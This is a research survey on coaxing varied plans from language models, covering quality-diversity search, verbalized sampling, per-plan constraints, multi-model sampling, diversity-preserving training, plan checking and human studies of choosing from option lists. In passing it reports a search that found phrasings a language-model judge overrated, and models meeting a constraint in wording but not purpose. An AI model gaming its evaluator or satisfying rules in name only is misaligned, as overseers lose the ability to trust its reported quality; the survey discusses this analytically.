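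The advantage also shrank when people judged the texts. On short stories and opinion pieces, QDAIF clearly beat every alternative on the score the language model calculated. But when the researchers and some colleagues rated samples without knowing which method produced them, QDAIF scored 0.772 and repeated use of one fixed prompt scored 0.767. They rated individual texts from the fixed prompt slightly higher, at 4.13 compared with 3.90 for QDAIF's. For QDAIF's texts, they agreed with the language model about the category 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

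Later systems use similar grids when writing programs. *MadEvolve* (2026) describes these grids as a core part of systems such as AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to discover algorithms. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), language models write heuristics, the functions that guide a symbolic planner by estimating the remaining cost, and the grid sorts them by speed and how informative they are. This produces a variety of planning tools rather than a variety of plans.

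Using only one model to write the variations can limit what the search finds. *DEI* (2026) argues that every model favours certain programs because of its training, so running more copies of it adds less variety than combining different models. This claim fits the evidence on mode collapse. A grid can preserve an unusual plan only after a model has written it.

### Switching strategies when an agent gets stuck

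*Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to an agent that carries objects around a simulated house. A 10 × 10 grid stores sets of instructions for exploring, judging progress and recovering from failures. One descriptor is the share of the agent's actions that gather information. The other compares actions that advance the task with actions that repeat or undo earlier work.

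The program builds the grid before the task starts by running the agent with each new set of instructions and recording what it does. If the agent later makes no progress for ten steps, the program returns it to its last checkpoint and switches to the untried set of instructions whose behaviour differs most from that of the current set.

With GPT-4, the agent's success score was 0.47. CoELA, an earlier agent with separate modules for perception, planning and movement, scored 0.39, and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 0.24. In tests that removed parts of the system, the score fell to 0.31 with the same grid but no switching, and to 0.41 with switching that ignored how the instructions differed. So the stored variety helped mainly because the agent could try something else after getting stuck, and choosing a very different alternative helped a little more.

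A company migrating its database can't do this as freely. The program can return the simulated house to a checkpoint, but after a botched migration some customers may already have lost data or gone without the service. The system also chose the alternatives itself, so the results don't show how well a person would choose from the grid.

Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) preserve variety without descriptors in *SWARMRESEARCH*. They observed that coding agents working for hours on one program tend to settle on one approach and make small improvements to it. Agents that shared their findings did the same, because they abandoned their own ideas once they saw another agent's better score. In SwarmResearch, each agent works on a separate copy of the program and sees only that copy's history. A coordinating agent sees all the results and decides which copies to develop further.

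SwarmResearch beat CORAL, a system whose agents share a memory, on 10 of 15 optimisation tasks and matched it on two. Each system ran once per task with a $50 budget, so luck may explain some of the individual results. Keeping agents separate could also be useful for a short list, because an agent that has just written plan A is probably more likely to write another overnight copy than an agent that hasn't seen plan A.

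### Choosing the descriptors

A grid can show only the differences its designer thought of. Without the reversibility descriptor, plans B and C would share the cell for short interruptions, and the program would discard C because it costs more. The reviewer could not tell from the finished grid that C had existed. The program would also discard plan D, even if the company had a licence only for D's tools, unless the evaluation took licences into account.

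This problem arose when QDAIF was used to generate stories about a spy and a politician. The descriptor was which character was the hero, and many stories focused on that character at the expense of how the two interacted, which a writer would naturally care about. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to propose descriptors. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) uses such a process to compare machine-learning methods. Language models draft a list of design choices and their possible values, human experts comment, and the models revise the list until the experts accept it. The same process could work for migrations, and the experts would have to review the list only once for many tasks.

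Descriptors also affect how well the search works. In a maze, the robot's final position is a good descriptor because a program that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit. Pugh and colleagues found that descriptors unrelated to quality can make good solutions harder to find, and in very deceptive problems the search may miss the best ones. They address this by guiding the search with several sets of descriptors at once. Reversibility may well need to be combined with other descriptors in this way, since making a plan easier to reverse doesn't generally make it cheaper.

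### Mistakes in the evaluation

A judge's mistakes do more damage in this kind of search than in a single review. Suppose the program drops the backup from plan A. The new plan costs 9 instead of 10, so if the judge misses the omission, the faulty plan replaces A. If the judge also takes "overnight maintenance" to mean a brief interruption, the faulty plan goes into plan B's cell and replaces B instead. Even if the judge misses only 1% of such faults, the chance that it misses at least one in 200 faulty plans is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

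QDAIF's results suggest that this happens in practice. The language model's quality ratings mostly agreed with people's, but less so for texts it rated between 0.995 and 1, which the search is most likely to keep. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that the judge overrated. GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same poem never differed by more than a point, but consistent ratings can still be wrong. The researchers suggest using several different models as judges, which would help if the models make different mistakes.

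Checking plans more carefully makes the search slower. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. QDAIF's story experiments ran for 2,000 rounds. An engineer who spent five minutes on each of 2,000 migration plans would need about 167 hours. A simulator of the company's systems would be faster, if one exists.

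A smaller search takes less compute but gives less reason to trust the winners. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated 30 candidates per run and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. Each cell therefore received at most two candidates on average, so many of the "best" solutions were compared with few or no others.

Vassiliades and Mouret also argue that the best solutions in different cells tend to have much in common, so they combine these solutions to speed up the search. The migration plans fit this pattern, since they all start with a backup and check the data before switching. Filling more cells therefore doesn't remove the risk that every plan shares a fault.

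### From a full grid to a short list

Mouret and Clune's map of neural networks had 512 × 512 cells, or 262,144 in all. A researcher can use such a map to see how performance varies, but nobody could read a plan in every cell. A reviewer might care about downtime, the damage from a failure, cost, reversibility and what the plan assumes. Dividing each of these into only three levels gives 243 cells, which is still too many to review.

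The program therefore has to choose again, and the choice can bring back the earlier problems. If it shows the three cheapest plans in the grid, it may drop plan C after all. If it shows the three furthest apart, it may pick extremes that nobody wants.

It could instead show the grid, with a one-line summary in each filled cell, and let the reviewer open the plans that look promising. A reviewer who needs the service back by morning could rule out every cell where the outage would last past then before reading any plan in full. This would save a lot of reading if the downtime estimates are right.

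## Getting distinct plans from language models

Several methods can get a language model to write plans it would otherwise rarely produce. Anyone who uses a model can change the prompt or ask a second model. Only people who can change the model's weights can retrain it. The table compares the main methods for getting five plans.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
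| Repeated sampling | the same prompt each time | five independent plans | five calls | nearly all are plan A |
| Higher temperature | the same prompt, with flatter probabilities | five independent plans | five calls | errors and garbled text |
| List | one prompt asking for five plans | one list | one call | less care for each plan |
| Verbalized sampling | one prompt asking for five plans with probabilities | one list with numbers | one call | as for a list |
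| Separate constraints | a different limit or assumption in each prompt | one plan per constraint | six calls, one of them to find the constraints | a plan that meets its constraint in name only |
| Strategy first | a prompt for ideas, then one for details | one plan per idea | at least two stages | ideas that fail in the details |
| Several models | the same prompt to each model | each model's favourite | one call per model | models with the same favourite |
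| Retraining | many practice tasks and a way to score answers | a more varied model | a training run | variety only of the kind that the training rewarded |

### Asking again, and at a higher temperature

If a plan has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the earlier example, Plan C had a 5% share after training, so a reviewer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a 0.1% share, the reviewer would need almost 3,000.

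D'Aliberti and colleagues collected 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, but these missed most of the known solutions. Each equation problem had at least five known solutions, and the model found an average of 1.91 at the easiest level and about one at the two harder levels. Increasing the number of answers from 256 to 512 added nothing measurable at those harder levels and at most 0.27 more colourings per problem on the graph problems. On the ingredient problems, which are the most like planning, the model kept finding new solutions, but the extra 256 answers added only 0.6 to 0.7 solutions per problem.

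Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the software draws from them. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). In the earlier example, training cubed the base model's shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 3 takes the cube root, so it would restore the original shares if it acted on whole plans.

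Temperature acts on each token, so raising it harms a long plan much more than a one-word answer. If each token in a 500-token plan has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the plan has a 61% chance of containing no bad tokens. If a higher temperature raises the risk per token to 1%, that chance falls below 1%.

d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature for three leading models, with these results:

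| Model | Temperature | Correct answers | Different correct solutions in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 0 → 2 | 62.1% → 55.9% | 0.67 → 1.15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 → 1.5 | 98.7% → 96.4% | 1.61 → 1.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 → 1.5 | 96.6% → 21.3% | 1.93 → 0.98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained some variety, with a modest trade-off. Grok's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Kimi K3 lost about half its variety because most of its answers reached the length limit.

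Raising the temperature also did little to diversify brainstorming in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026). Increasing GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 raised the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2 the text was often too garbled to categorise. Many users couldn't change the temperature anyway. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), which compares ways to get varied responses, left out its high-temperature methods for commercial models because those models don't allow temperature changes while they reason.

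### Several plans in one response

When a model writes five plans in one response, the earlier plans are in its context as it writes the next, so it can avoid repeating them. With verbalized sampling, a prompt that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model also gives a probability with each response. The prompt can include an instruction to sample from all possible responses or only from unusual ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

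Their explanation is that a model which has lost its variety still gives its most typical response, but which response is most typical depends on the request. Asked to "tell me a joke about coffee", the model gives one particular joke. Asked for five jokes, it gives a list, and lists in the training text usually contain different items. Asked for jokes with their probabilities, it should give a list that resembles the spread of jokes the base model learned. If this is right, the model still favors its most typical response, and a user who asked for five migration plans twice might well get much the same list both times.

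The experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. Verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one response at a time, as measured by numerical representations of the texts' meaning. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
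|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list, but most of the improvement for poems and stories came from the probabilities.

Another experiment followed one open model through its training. When the model wrote one poem at a time, its variety score fell from 20.8% to 10.8% during training on people's preferences. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed around 30%, compared with 45.4% for the base model. This suggests that the trained model kept much of its variety but didn't show it in response to ordinary requests, which is encouraging for anyone who can't retrain a model.

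Quality is harder to judge. On 40 questions such as "name a US state", verbalized sampling found more of the right answers, and almost all its answers were correct, but naming a state requires no planning. In the writing tasks, both plain lists and the basic form of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Asking the larger models to reason first, or spreading the request over several turns, avoided the loss. Quality also fell when a single call asked for too many responses. Because a migration plan is much longer than a joke, the number of plans a call can request without lowering quality is probably small.

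In the test closest to practical use, two models wrote 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt. Smaller models were then trained on the problems and tested on three mathematics benchmarks. Their average score was 32.8% before this training, 30.6% after training on problems written one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. The variety was useful here, though a single reader may not benefit from it as a training set does.

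Later tests also favour asking for many answers at once, but they don't show how much asking for probabilities helps. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced 2 different airports, while a single request for a distribution produced 35. The single request asked for many destinations as well as their probabilities, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the most varied answers by asking for all of them in one prompt instead of one or two at a time.

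*DivAlgo* (2026) is more relevant to plans because it counts different algorithms for the same programming problem. With three open models, verbalized sampling raised a score that works like an effective number of algorithms by between 0.38 and 4.13. Generating solutions iteratively under constraints raised it by between 0.98 and 6.22. Both methods did much better than changing the temperature. The best method for a single model reached only 70% of the variety found in the same number of human solutions.

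A developer could start by prompting for a plain list of three to five plans, then request a probability for each if the plans come out too similar. Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely it is to give that answer, not of how likely the plan is to work. A plan may have a low probability because it is bad.

### A different constraint for each plan

The developer can also change the prompt between calls to encourage different answers. Gacha Decoding describes adding a random string of characters or a randomly chosen persona. These methods are appealing because they require no knowledge of the task.

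Adding a random string or a role to the prompt seems to have little effect on its own. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades in 100 answers without random strings and 16 with them. Telling a model "You are role 3" also produced much less variety when the model had not been trained to use the roles. A persona may do more, but "you are a cautious engineer" could easily change the tone of a migration plan and leave the overnight copy in place.

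A constraint on a plan's substance is harder to satisfy by rewording an earlier plan. For example, "No customer may lose the service for more than ten minutes" excludes plans A, A2 and D, while "Don't use the usual tools" excludes only A and A2 and encourages the model to propose D. The results in *DivAlgo* support using constraints, and so does the earlier poetry experiment, in which naming a genre and tone for each poem worked about as well as an evolutionary search.

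The most useful constraints for a reviewer are probably assumptions about facts the agent doesn't know. If the agent doesn't know whether the old system can take extra load, it can write one plan that assumes the system can and another that assumes it can't. The reviewer then learns what the choice depends on, which a list of five supposedly different plans may not reveal.

A constraint that no plan can meet is dangerous because models tend to produce a plan anyway. They may also follow a constraint's wording but not its purpose, for example with a plan that lists a ten-minute outage but copies everything while the service is stopped.

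### Choosing a strategy before the details

A plan's first few sentences commit the model to an approach, and most of the later text only adds detail. Several methods therefore search among short descriptions of approaches before generating full plans.

Tree of Thoughts, introduced in 2023, extends a partial solution in several ways, has the model score the results and continues from the best. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, used a version for planning that works like this:

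1. For each partial plan, the model proposes three continuations of one to three actions.
2. A separate call scores each longer plan from 0 to 10.
3. The program keeps the two best and repeats the process, six rounds in all.
4. The model completes the best partial plan.

This used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly for a plan, and it solved fewer tasks with three of the four models. GPT-4o solved 42.5% of the solvable tasks, compared with 57.5% when asked directly. The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and weren't trained for long reasoning, so newer ones may do better. But the method also returns only one plan, which is a drawback for making a short list. It keeps two partial plans but selects them by score alone, so both could be overnight copies.

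PlanSearch aims for variety more directly. The model writes observations about a programming problem, combines different observations into plain-language plans, and then writes the code. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this method to solve 77.0% of the problems in a competitive programming benchmark within 200 attempts. Ordinary repeated sampling solved at best 60.6% within the same number of attempts, and the best result from a single attempt was 41.4%. The variety of the ideas accurately predicted the gain from searching.

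This is strong evidence that ideas are a good place to look for variety, but weaker evidence that this variety helps human reviewers. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if any of the 200 programs passes its tests, but a company can't run 200 migrations to see which one works, and no reviewer will read 200 plans.

More recent work uses the same order in simpler forms. One method in *Gacha Decoding*'s comparison draws a short idea or plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes the full response in a separate call. This confines the risk of garbled text to a few sentences, which seems a sensible use of temperature where that setting is available. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried asking for four to ten subgoals before the actions. This used only twice as many tokens as a direct request, and success rose from 57.5% to 75.0% for GPT-4o and from 45.0% to 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.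 With only 40 solvable tasks, neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. An iterative method did best in *DivAlgo*'s tests, which suggests that constraints matter at least as much as the order of writing.

### Asking different models

Using two models can produce more distinct answers than using one, because each model may repeat a different answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from one leading model with four from each of two. Each of the 21 pairs they tested found more distinct solutions than its two models averaged when used alone, by 0.12 to 0.27 of a solution. Ten pairs also beat the better of their two models. For the other 11, a user who knew which model was more varied would have done at least as well by asking only that model eight times.

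Liu and colleagues looked for the best way to combine 18 open models on everyday requests that have many good answers. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers in a list divided by the highest total possible for a list of that length. If plans A, A2 and D each scored 8 out of 10 but counted as one answer, a list of the three would have a coverage of 8/30, or 27%. A list of plans A, B and C, which are distinct, would have a coverage of 24/30, or 80%, with the same scores.

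With 50 answers per request, the best single model reached 23.8% on the main set of requests. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models gave 25.6%, though on a second set this split did slightly worse than the best model alone (45.6% against 47.0%). Picking the best model for each request would have given 33.0%, but nobody knows in advance which model that is. A small program trained to predict it reached 26.3%. Choosing a model at random gave 18.1%, so adding a weak model just because it is different can easily make the list worse.

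Using a second model brings real but small gains, and makes more sense alongside a good prompt than in place of one. It may be most useful when listing ideas or assumptions, where one new entry could lead to a whole plan. Different models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a plan works.

### Training a model to keep its alternatives

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model produces because it reinforces only those the model has just produced. d'Aliberti and colleagues address this with mode replay, which saves one example whenever the model finds a new kind of correct solution to a practice problem. Training regularly returns to the saved examples and gives each the same weight, however often the model has found that kind of solution. They call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives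 more weight to rare successes, and Re:Dr when they add it to another method, Dr.GRPO.

Let B be the saved examples for one problem, π(e) the model's probability of writing example e, and |e| the example's length in tokens. Replay lowers the loss

L = −(1/|B|) Σ log π(e)/|e|,

where the sum runs over the examples in B. Dividing by the length stops long examples from dominating.

d'Aliberti and colleagues analyze replay in a simplified model where each kind of solution has its own adjustable score. Replay changes the score of a saved kind in proportion to 1/k − π, where k is the number of saved kinds and π is that kind's current probability. Suppose the program has saved plans A, B and C, and the model now produces them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. The changes are proportional to −0.57, +0.24 and +0.32. Plan C's score increases most because it is the rarest, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning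 would barely change its score. They prove that, in this model and with a fixed store, the probability of a saved kind can never fall to zero.

The method worked well on small models. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding replay to Dr.GRPO raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 44% to 75%, and the effective number of solutions from 1.0 to 1.6. Replay increased training time by 2.4%. Saving only the first success for each problem gave 58% of the full method's improvement in PCMD, the paper's measure of variety, so part of the benefit comes from not forgetting earlier solutions.

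They also tested whether the extra solutions were useful by taking four correct answers to a problem, withdrawing an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checking whether any of the four still worked. Re:Dr raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on the graph problems and by 8 to 10 points on three other types, but hardly at all on the equations. Similarly, if a reviewer learns that the service can't be down tonight after all, the work doesn't have to start again as long as another plan on the list still works.

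Replay can't save a solution that the model has never found, and it needs a program that can recognise both a correct solution and its kind. Results also depend on how the kinds are defined. On the harder Python problems, Re:Dr gained 0.42 of a solution per problem. When the researchers counted a factor and its partner (such as 3 and 5 for 15) as the same, the benefit disappeared, although it remained with a differently worded prompt. A migration agent trained on loosely defined kinds could learn to produce plan D.

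MoDA, the method that *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces, doesn't need a checker for correct solutions. During training, six copies of a prompt tell the model that it is role 1, role 2 and so on. Each answer earns a reward of roughly

quality + gate × distance to the most similar other answer − penalties.

A second model scores the quality of each answer. The gate is 1 if the score is above a threshold based on five answers from the original model, and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being different. Answers are penalized for being too long, switching languages or having faulty formatting. When the prompt doesn't include a role, the trained model answers normally.

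After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18 before. With reasoning turned off, the average distance between its answers on four sets of creative and scientific tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.42, and its accuracy on general benchmarks also improved. Rewarding only variety made the answers given under the roles so bad that accuracy collapsed.

The results were weaker elsewhere. On a test that asked for a future research paper based on earlier ones, perhaps the closest to planning, the distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 and quality fell slightly. With reasoning turned on, answers to one set of creative tasks became far more varied, but their quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. In one published example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The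 trained model named six different books, but, oddly, four of them had "night" or "midnight" in the title. The distance measure rewards texts that differ in meaning, and plan D might also earn part of that reward.

Other methods change less of the model or a different part of the training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's original layers back into the trained model. This increased variety on questions with many answers while keeping most answers correct, and adding verbalized sampling increased variety further. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different correct solutions on demand before reinforcement learning, so that it has more kinds of correct solutions to learn from in mathematics and programming.

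### Why validity comes before variety

A broken plan often looks like a new option. Suppose a model drafts a version of plan B but leaves out the step that mirrors new writes, so the plan becomes "back up, copy everything, check, switch". This plan has no long outage, puts less load on the old system, and totals 8 under the earlier costs, compared with 10 for A and B. It would be the most attractive plan on the list, but it would lose every change customers made during the copy.

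Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues show how common such errors can be. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, including moving network traffic between servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. Each task had a formal model of its actions, which was hidden from the language models, and a program used it to check every step. With each of six prompting methods, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Such plans accounted for 89% of the failed plans. Plans that ran correctly but missed the goal were much rarer. The best combination, GPT-4o reasoning step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks.

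Current models surely make fewer of these errors than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. But the tasks were easier than a real migration, since the description stated every rule and nothing unexpected happened. Even if nine in ten plans were valid, a list of five would contain at least one invalid plan 41% of the time, assuming independent errors.

The models were particularly bad at recognising impossible tasks, doing so in only 32 of 360 attempts, 13 of them on a single task. One kind of impossible task required a server to take on more load than it could hold, as plan B would with an old system that had no spare capacity. The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Asking for a plan under every possible assumption will therefore also produce plans for assumptions under which no plan can work.

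Having the same model review its work didn't help much. In one method, the model checked its drafts for mechanical faults such as unknown names, which never raised success by more than five points. In another test, a second call to the model reviewed each action before the agent took it. With this critic, 66% of attempts ended in an impossible action, compared with 67% without it. The critic had only the information the agent had already seen. A check needs independent access to the facts, through a formal model, a test system or a person who knows the database.

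Running the check before the program merges duplicates also avoids losing a workable option. Suppose the program merged first, putting plans A and D in one group and keeping only D. If the company then turned out to have no licence for D's tools, the overnight copy would disappear from the list, although plan A would have worked.

### A procedure for the migration

These findings suggest a way for an agent to prepare a short list for the database migration:

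1. **List the assumptions.** The agent asks a model, or preferably two, what would have to be true of the company for different kinds of migration to make sense. It asks for the whole list in one response.
2. **Remove what is already settled.** The agent looks up whatever it can, such as the load on the old system, and asks the user about anything that takes one short question. Only open assumptions remain.
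3. **Draft one plan per assumption.** Each draft comes from a new call that doesn't show the other drafts. The prompt states the assumption, asks for an outline of the approach and then for the steps, in a fixed format with named actions.
4. **Check every step.** A program starts from the known facts plus the assumption, tests each action's preconditions and updates the facts. If a step fails, it sends the model the step and the missing fact. After two failed repairs, it records that it found no valid plan under that assumption.
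5. **Merge duplicates.** The program groups valid plans that have the same consequences for customers, the same risks and the same way back. It keeps the cheapest plan in each group and notes any difference in tools.
6. **Show what is left.** Every plan appears with its assumption, even if there are fewer plans than the user requested.

One run might go as follows:

| Open assumption | Draft | Check | Short list |
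|---|---|---|---|
| The service can be down all night | plan A | valid | A |
| Staff need a warning before the outage | plan A2 | valid | merged with A |
| The company can license other tools | plan D | valid | merged with A, with a note on tools |
| The old system can bear extra load | plan B without "mirror new writes" | fails at "check", valid after repair | B |
| Customers can move in groups | plan C | valid | C |

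The fourth draft fails because "check" requires the copy to contain every change. Plan A ensures this by stopping the service, but in this draft customers are still changing records and nothing passes those changes on to the copy. The program reports the missing fact, the model adds the mirroring step, and the draft becomes plan B.

This run needs seven calls: one for the assumptions, five for the drafts and one for the repair. Using a second model in step 1 would add an eighth. Repeated sampling would need 59 calls for a good chance of seeing plan C. The action model in step 4 takes more effort than the calls, because an engineer has to write it. It could be quite short, since the plans here use only about a dozen actions, and the company could reuse it for later migrations. A fixed format shouldn't be much of an obstacle, because only 1.3% of the plans that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues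 collected without tool use were malformed. Without an action model, the agent could rehearse each plan on a small copy of the database, which would catch a missing step but perhaps not a shortage of capacity.

The procedure as a whole is untested. The evidence for separate constraints comes from programs and poems. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues leave open whether a model would recover if a checker stopped it before an impossible action. Step 1 is probably the weakest, because a model that has settled on the overnight copy may list only the assumptions behind that plan, and it will never draft a plan whose assumption is missing from the list. Somebody who knows the company should read the list before step 3. Reading it takes a minute or two and is much easier than noticing a missing plan at the end.

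## Whether people decide better when shown several options

A short list that contains the right plan is useful only if the reviewer picks that plan. In the earlier example, showing plan B alone matched the reviewer's preference 58% of the time. A list of A and B always contains the better plan, but it improves on showing plan B alone only if the reviewer picks correctly more than 58% of the time. Choosing between the two at random would be correct only 50% of the time.

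Suppose that a single suggestion is right with probability p, a list contains the right option with probability c, and people pick that option when it is listed with probability s. If people always accept the single suggestion and always choose from the list, the list leads to the right choice more often when c × s is greater than p. Experiments on choice have measured these quantities, mostly with options much simpler than a plan.

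### A wildfire game with restricted choices

The largest of these experiments on a multi-step task used a game about fighting forest fires. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a total of 16,000 games on a map of 100 tiles. At every step, the player puts out one burning tile while other burning tiles may set fire to their neighbours. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

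An AI trained on the game gave each burning tile a value, and the program used these values to decide which tiles the player could choose. It scaled the values so that the best action scored 1 and the worst 0. The best action was always available, and any other action a was available if

q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε,

where q(a) is the action's scaled value, W is a small random boost and ε sets how much choice the player has. With ε at 1, the player could choose any burning tile. With ε at 0, usually only the AI's favourite was left. The boost makes average performance change smoothly with ε, which helps a search program find a good setting in fewer games.

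At the best setting, with ε at about 0.1, assisted players earned a reward 29.65% higher than unaided players, who could choose any burning tile. The reward counts every tile that catches fire as a loss, so the assisted players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. They also did 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. If unaided players lost 100 tiles, the AI would lose about 72 and the assisted players about 70. Most of the gain over unaided players therefore came from the AI's skill, and the players' choices added a little more. The 2.31% difference was statistically significant, but it is probably slightly too high because it comes from the best of dozens of settings.

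This is good evidence that a person choosing among an AI's best actions can beat both the person and the AI alone. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of showing a reviewer different plans, because the program selected actions for their high value and ignored how much they differed. Suppose the AI gave plan A a value of 1, A2 0.98, D 0.95, B 0.8 and C 0.6, and gave 0 to a plan without a backup. Without the random boost, an ε of 0.1 would produce a list of A, A2 and D, which are all the same overnight copy. Plan B would appear only when ε reached 0.2, and plan C when it reached 0.4.

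The game also blocked every other action. Players never saw a list they could ignore or a single recommendation they could accept or reject, so the gain may have come largely from preventing poor moves. Finding the best ε also took thousands of games, and a one-time task such as migrating a company's customer database doesn't offer that many trials.

### Choosing a label from a list

Experiments on labelling pictures come closer to isolating the effect of a list, because researchers can vary its length and know the right answer. Several of them use conformal prediction, a method for making lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. To aim for 90%, a program could work like this:

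1. It takes 99 pictures with known labels and records the probability that an image classifier gives the correct label of each.
2. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th, say 0.15.
3. For a new picture, it lists every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the new pictures resemble the old ones, the correct label will be on about 90% of the lists. An easy picture may get a list with one label, while a confusing one may get five.

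In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people should be allowed to reject such a list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The strict rule required people to choose a label from the list, while the lenient rule also let them choose "Other" and give a different label. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

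People were more accurate under the strict rule at every setting where the lists were competitive. Under the lenient rule, they rarely identified a picture correctly when its label was missing from the list. More often, the correct label was on the list and they still answered wrong. Some of those errors may have been wrong choices from the list, which the strict rule wouldn't prevent, so they may not fully explain its advantage. The study also found that, when the list contained the correct label, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy pictures.

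The strict rule would be dangerous for a migration, because a reviewer who had to approve one of three bad plans could lose the company's data. With pictures, the researchers could calibrate how often the correct label was missing from the options and check that the rule helped on average. An agent has no comparable collection of past migrations with known best plans.

### Lists that are sometimes one item long

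A list's length can also show people how sure the AI is. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared people's decisions with no help, with a list of the model's three most likely answers, and with a conformal list of varying length. They matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer equally often. The main trial had 450 people, 50 for each combination of condition and task. The three tasks were recognising objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name refers to.

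People answered significantly more accurately with lists of varying length than with lists of three answers on all three tasks. Lists of three were significantly better than no help on only two. List type had no consistent effect on speed. The varying lists were shorter on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 answers), and their length signalled the model's uncertainty. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

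The improvement was largest when the list had only one answer. A follow-up on the emotion task used the same model but slightly longer lists, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of any given length, so the drop came mainly from having fewer lists with a single answer. This counts against having an agent show three plans by default. It suggests that an agent should show more plans when it is unsure and only one when it isn't.

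Even with help, people were less accurate than the model alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, the model's first answer was right 67.2% of the time. The trial had no condition in which people always saw only the model's first answer, so it can't show whether a list works better than a single suggestion.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did compare showing people one suggested label with showing them several. Each of the 600 participants labeled 16 pictures, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, and the others saw the model's most likely label, its ten most likely labels, or a conformal list. Participants who disagreed with the suggestions could search for other labels. Twelve of the 16 pictures had heavy distortions, such as blur or frost, that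 the model had not been trained to handle.

Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with conformal lists. Help of any kind made a large difference, but nine additional labels raised accuracy by only one percentage point. These averages conceal much larger differences on the distorted pictures:

| Distorted pictures | No help | One label | Ten labels | Conformal list |
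|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with about 30 labels on the conformal list | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, with about 91 labels on the conformal list | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy distorted pictures, people were most accurate when shown one label (90%), compared with 86% for ten labels and 80% for conformal lists. The model was usually right on these pictures, so more labels mostly gave people more chances to choose a wrong one. The displays of one and ten labels also showed the model's confidence in each label, which may have helped.

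The first row of the table is the best evidence here for showing several options. The model's top-ranked label was usually wrong, and people who saw only that label did worse than people who saw none. A longer list let them choose a different one. In the second row, though, the ten labels included the correct one only about 20% of the time, and accuracy fell to 30%, below the 52% people reached without help. A list that omits the right answer can apparently lower accuracy more than a single wrong suggestion does.

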